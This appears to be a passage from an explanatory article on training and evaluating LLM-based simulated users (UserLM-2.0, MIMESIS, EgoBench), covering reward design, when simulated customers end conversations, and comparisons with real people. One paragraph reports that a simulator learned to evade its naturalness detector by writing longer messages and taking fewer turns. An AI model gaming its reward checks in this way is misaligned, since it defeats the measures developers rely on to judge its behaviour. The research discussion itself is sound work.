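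In one of the paper's main results, GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Premature stops can't explain the difference, because the ban kept UserLM-8b from stopping. But UserLM-8b revealed about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for the GPT-4o user, so part of the drop may come from information it never gave.

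### A reward for ending on time

Gul and colleagues trained a successor, UserLM-2.0, to state everything in its brief while still sounding like a person. They started with the same kind of imitation, but dropped conversations in which the person left after one message. They then trained the simulator with reinforcement learning, using a chatbot as the assistant.

Each task has between one and seven sub-goals. In one example from the prompts, the user wants to know whether quantum mechanics challenges Einstein's determinism, what other scientists thought, and what the philosophical implications are. The simulator sees only a general description of the task, while a judge model checks the user's messages against the list of sub-goals.

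The reward for a conversation is

r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its brief, repeats itself word for word or starts writing the assistant's lines, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of sub-goals that the simulator has stated. Naturalness is 1 if a small model trained to recognise simulated users classifies the messages as human, and 0 if it doesn't. Termination is +0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after stating every sub-goal, −0.2 if it ends the conversation before then, and 0 if it never ends the conversation.

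The table works this out for the conversation about Einstein, assuming it passes the quality check.

| What the simulated user does | Coverage | Naturalness | Termination | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States all three sub-goals, then ends | 1.00 | 1 | +0.2 | 2.20 |
| States all three, never ends | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| States two, never ends | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 |
| States two, then ends | 0.67 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.47 |
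| States all three, then ends, but sounds artificial | 1.00 | 0 | +0.2 | 1.20 |

If the simulator leaves one question unasked, its reward is 0.73 lower than the best result, and the termination term accounts for more than half of that difference. But sounding natural counts for so much that a convincing user who leaves too early gets a higher reward than an artificial one who asks everything.

The two values of 0.2 also determine how sure the simulator should be before it ends the conversation. If p is the probability that it has stated everything, ending is worth 0.2p − 0.2(1 − p) on average. This is positive when p is above one half, which is the threshold at the simulator's last opportunity to stop. Earlier, it should wait until it is surer, because it could still raise its coverage.

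The simulator gets the bonus only if the sub-goals appear in messages before the one with the end token. Asking the final question and ending the conversation in the same message doesn't qualify, so the rule rewards waiting for the assistant's answer.

The judge makes this signal noisy. On a sample of conversations, its count of covered sub-goals differed from a stronger model's labels by 0.77 on average. If it misses one sub-goal, a user who left at the right moment gets −0.2 instead of +0.2.

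### How often the trained simulator ended conversations

Gul and colleagues tested the simulators on 2,000 tasks, with four conversations per task and at most six user messages in each. UserLM-2.0 ended 82.8% of its conversations. The table shows how this compares with other simulators and how it changes with the number of sub-goals.

| Simulated user | Ended, all tasks | Ended, one sub-goal | Ended, seven sub-goals | Coverage, seven sub-goals |
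|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-2.0 | 82.8% | 98% | 66% | 79% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 62.5% | 94% | 33% | 59% |
| UserLM-8b | 37.5% | 68% | 13% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted | 91.1% | 91% | 91% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 49.8% | 72% | 30% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 21.8% | 31% | 8% | 75% |

A simulator trained with every reward except the one for termination ended only 32.6% of conversations, about half as many as before reinforcement learning. Training on the other rewards had apparently made it more likely to keep talking. The coverage reward could have this effect, because an extra message can add a sub-goal but never remove one. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because a version trained without either the coverage or the termination reward ended only 30.3%. The model that judges naturalness may have contributed, since it was trained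 on real conversations in which the person had stated the whole task.

The naturalness reward can also shorten conversations. In early experiments, Gul and colleagues didn't update the model that recognises simulated users. Within 75 training steps, the simulator had learned to evade detection by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. They now retrain that model every 25 steps. Reinforcement learning can change when a simulator leaves even if nobody intended to reward an earlier or later ending.

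UserLM-8b ended far fewer conversations than its training data would suggest. With a 50% chance of leaving after each reply, it would have ended about 97% of them within six messages, but it ended only 37.5%. It also often drifted, with 31% of its messages covering no sub-goal. In long tasks, it therefore left some conversations too soon and often stayed in others without finishing its brief.

### An end token at the wrong moment still counts

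The table measures how often the user wrote an end token, not whether it did so at the right moment. Prompted Qwen3.5-9B has the highest rate in the test, but it ended about 91% of conversations whether the task had one sub-goal or seven. With seven, it stated only 66% of them on average. At most 66% of those conversations could therefore have covered every sub-goal, so it must have ended at least a quarter of them with something unsaid. A simulator can have a high rate of endings even if its endings depend little on its task.

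A missing end token isn't always a mistake either. A user with seven things to ask may still have one left at the sixth message, and then it is right not to have ended the conversation. But unstated sub-goals can't explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results on the simplest tasks, which have only one. It stated that sub-goal in 95% of those conversations and ended 31%, so in at least 64% it had stated the sub-goal and was still sending messages at the limit. Some of those messages may have been sensible follow-up questions, but across all tasks, 57% of its messages only repeated sub-goals it had already stated.

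The combined measure, which Gul and colleagues call validity, is stricter. A valid conversation must contain an end token, pass the quality check, cover at least 80% of the sub-goals and register as natural on at least one of three detectors. Of UserLM-2.0's conversations, 46.2% were valid, compared with 18.1% for the version without the termination reward. Some of that gap exists by definition, because a conversation without an end token can't be valid. Under the 80% threshold, a conversation with five or more sub-goals can be valid even if the user leaves one out.

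For agents that use tools, the larger problem is that a sub-goal counts once the user has stated it, even if the agent has done nothing about it. Suppose Dana has two sub-goals, to return her kettle and to change her address, and she states both. When the agent asks, "Shall I go ahead?", she answers "Yes, please" and adds the end token. Under the termination rule she earns +0.2, because she stated both sub-goals in earlier messages. If she stays to hear what happened but never writes the token, she earns 0. The rule would encourage the premature stop that Kantharuban and Mueller found in their transcripts.

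The reward suits the chatbot conversations it comes from, where the assistant's reply is all the user can get. Gul and colleagues say that UserLM-2.0 covers only such conversations, and that a simulator for agents would need to learn, among other things, how users check completed tasks. One possible change is to give the bonus only after the agent has reported an outcome for every request, whether or not the report is true, since a real customer often can't tell.

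### A simulator for training agents

Phan and colleagues built their simulator, MIMESIS, for training agents. They first trained it to predict people's next messages in 21.2 million examples. They then trained it to write a private thought before each public message, using 2,155 conversations in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, one of which teaches it 13 awkward habits that they found in those conversations.

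One of these habits is dropping a request before the assistant has resolved it. The simulated user practises it in customer-support scenarios, for up to eight messages. A judge gives four scores, for how clearly the user shows the habit (e), whether it comes at a suitable time (p), whether it seems natural (n) and whether it fits the facts of the case (c). The reward is

r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5.

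Timing makes up 30% of the total score, so a user who abandons a request convincingly but at a completely unsuitable moment can still score 0.7 out of 1. Fit with the facts makes up only 10%. In a third of the scenarios the user has no awkward habit, so training also covers ordinary cooperation.

A simulator can also abandon a request without ending the conversation. Dana could get her refund and keep chatting, but never return to her question about the address. The agent would have no reason to hang up, yet an end-state check that requires the new address would still give it a score of 0. A simulator with this habit can therefore cause the same undeserved failures as one that stops too early.

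Phan and colleagues keep the simulator fixed while they train an agent. During this training, the task's stopping condition or the turn limit can end a conversation that the simulated user would have continued. In their test with nine unfamiliar simulated users, training with MIMESIS instead of GPT-5.5 raised the agent's score by 1.46 to 4.55 points, depending on the user.

Another method raised the average score from 29.54 to 31.09. After each conversation, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, and writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gives more weight to the parts of the agent's reply that look better given the note. The agent works without the notes.

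These gains show that the choice of simulator matters, but not how much the way conversations end contributed. MIMESIS and GPT-5.5 differ in almost everything a user can do, and all nine test users were simulators. The private thoughts could help separate the effect of endings from that of the other differences. If a developer kept them for every abandoned conversation, they might show whether the simulated user left satisfied, annoyed or by mistake, although a model's stated reason can be wrong.

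### Should a simulated customer walk out?

Researchers disagree about what simulated users are for. MIMESIS argues that they should give up when people would, even if this leaves the task unfinished. An agent that asks for the same order number four times should lose the customer, and if the simulator answers every time, the agent learns that there is no penalty for repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues made this argument in 2021 for their simulated emotional film-goers.

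*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with such users. It has 1,590 tasks in which an agent watches a short first-person video, talks to a simulated user and changes a database, for example by adding the wine in the video to a shopping cart. The user is cooperative in the easy mode, but in the hard mode may be impatient, mention irrelevant things, or leave if the agent's replies are too long or full of text that isn't ordinary language.

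Seven of the eight agents did worse in the hard mode. The best one, Gemini-3.1-Pro, fell from 36.2% to 27.0%, while GLM-5V-Turbo rose slightly, from 11.2% to 12.0%. Qwen3-VL-235B had the largest relative fall. It made 27.9% of the required tool calls in the easy mode and 7.1% in the hard mode. Its conversations may have ended before it had done much, but irrelevant remarks could also have confused it. The hard mode changes several things at once, so we can't tell from the scores how much harm the departures did.

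The exits in this benchmark have an advantage over those learned from chat logs because they depend on something the agent controls. An agent trained with such users would learn to write short, plain replies. This would help real customers if they also leave when a message is long, but not if they would rather read the details before agreeing to a purchase.

The other side wants the simulated user to stay until the agent has either done the task or clearly failed, because an end-state check is only a valid test if the agent has had time to act. Real users' departures are also poor training data, since chat logs seldom show why someone left. On this view, the simulated user should talk like a real customer, but a rule should decide when it may leave.

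*EgoBench* partly follows this approach. A separate model keeps a summary of which steps the agent has completed, and another checks each of the user's messages before the agent sees it. It checks whether the user stays in role, follows the instructions, resists misleading suggestions and corrects contradictions. None of these checks directly concerns when the user leaves, so a user who says yes and leaves could pass them all.

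### Matching how often people leave is not enough

For training, why simulated users leave matters more than whether they leave as often as people do. Suppose that 2% of real customers leave when an agent asks a question once, and 18% leave when it asks it twice. If agents do each half the time, 10% of customers leave overall. A simulator that leaves 10% of the time regardless of what the agent does would match that rate.

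Now suppose asking once leads to success with 75% of the customers who stay, and asking twice with 80%. With real customers, asking once succeeds 73.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.98) and asking twice 65.6% (0.80 × 0.82). With the simulator, asking once succeeds 67.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.90) and asking twice 72% (0.80 × 0.90). An agent trained with the simulator would therefore learn to ask twice, even though asking once works better with real customers. It would learn the same thing from a simulator that never left, so the random exits would add noise without making the training more realistic.

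The F1 score for UserLM-8b is better than a comparison of rates because it depends on where the endings fall. But it comes from chats that the person could leave without losing anything, so it doesn't show whether the simulator would leave after a shop asked it the same question twice.

### Comparisons with people

An agent should succeed about as often with simulated customers as with real people if the simulation is close enough. Phan and colleagues tested both resemblance and success on τ-bench, using measures from Zhou and colleagues' study of people who played the customer. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely each simulator matched people's conversational style and their reactions to the agent's errors. The last column is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, across easier and harder tasks, so lower is better.

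| Simulated user | Style | Reactions to errors | Gap in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMESIS-9B | 51.8 | 92.5 | 0.069 |
| Osim-8B | 62.1 | 90.5 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.9 | 46.4 | 0.174 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 82.8 | 0.188 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7 | 58.7 | 0.469 |
| People compared with people | 87.4 | 93.5 | 0.081 |

Style is a poor guide to outcomes. Qwen3-8B sounded more like people than MIMESIS did, but its gap in success was almost seven times as large. Reactions to errors seem to be a better guide, which would support those who want simulators to show annoyance. MIMESIS and Osim-8B, another simulator trained on human behaviour, scored best on reactions and had the smallest gaps in the table. But Qwen3.5-9B reacted much less like people than GPT-5.5 did and still had a slightly smaller gap.

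Those two simulators were also wrong in opposite directions. The same agent's success rate was at least 18 points higher with GPT-5.5 as the customer than with real people, and 14.9 points lower with Qwen3.5-9B. Although the table gives the two simulators similar gaps, the customers would be too easy for an agent trained with GPT-5.5 and too hard for one trained with Qwen3.5-9B.

Agreement on outcomes can be misleading too. With each of the three leading commercial models as the customer, the agent's success rate was about 20 points higher than with real people. If a developer made one of these simulators leave at random in about a quarter of conversations, and the agent received no reward when it left, the success rate would fall to roughly the human level. The simulator would then look well calibrated, although it would still be too helpful to agents while it stayed and would leave for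 no reason. Comparing easy and hard tasks separately might reveal this, but only if the gap with real people differed between them.

Kantharuban and Mueller compared why conversations failed as well as how often. The user was to blame for failure about as often with real people as with GPT-5.4 Mini playing the customer without a persona. This supports the case for imperfect simulated users, since real people also cause tasks to fail. However, the simulator could still have made different mistakes from real people, or made them at different points in the conversation.

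Their results with personas support the other side. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was given a RealUserSim persona, which is drawn from real conversations, it was responsible for most of the labelled failures. Their own personas raised its share much less. Material from real people can therefore make a simulator behave much less like a real person, perhaps because a model told that its character is impatient exaggerates the trait.

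Both human studies provide little evidence about annoyed departures. The participants were playing customers from written instructions, with no refund of their own at stake, so they probably had less reason to walk out than real customers and perhaps more reason to finish. Zhou and colleagues found that people object to an agent's mistakes more openly than simulators do. That is good evidence for simulating complaints but weaker evidence for simulating exits, because a person can complain and stay.

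Until there is better evidence, developers could keep the two kinds of user separate, as *EgoBench* does with its easy and hard modes. In most training conversations, the customer would complain when the agent made a mistake but stay until the agent reported an outcome. In a smaller, labelled share, the customer could leave for a specific reason, such as being asked the same question a third time, and would use a different stop signal from the one a satisfied customer uses. Developers could then see whether the agent was losing fewer annoyed customers because it had become less repetitive or because it had stopped asking for confirmation. To set the rate of such exits, they would need records from a real shop showing what the agent did just before each customer left and whether the customer's request was complete.
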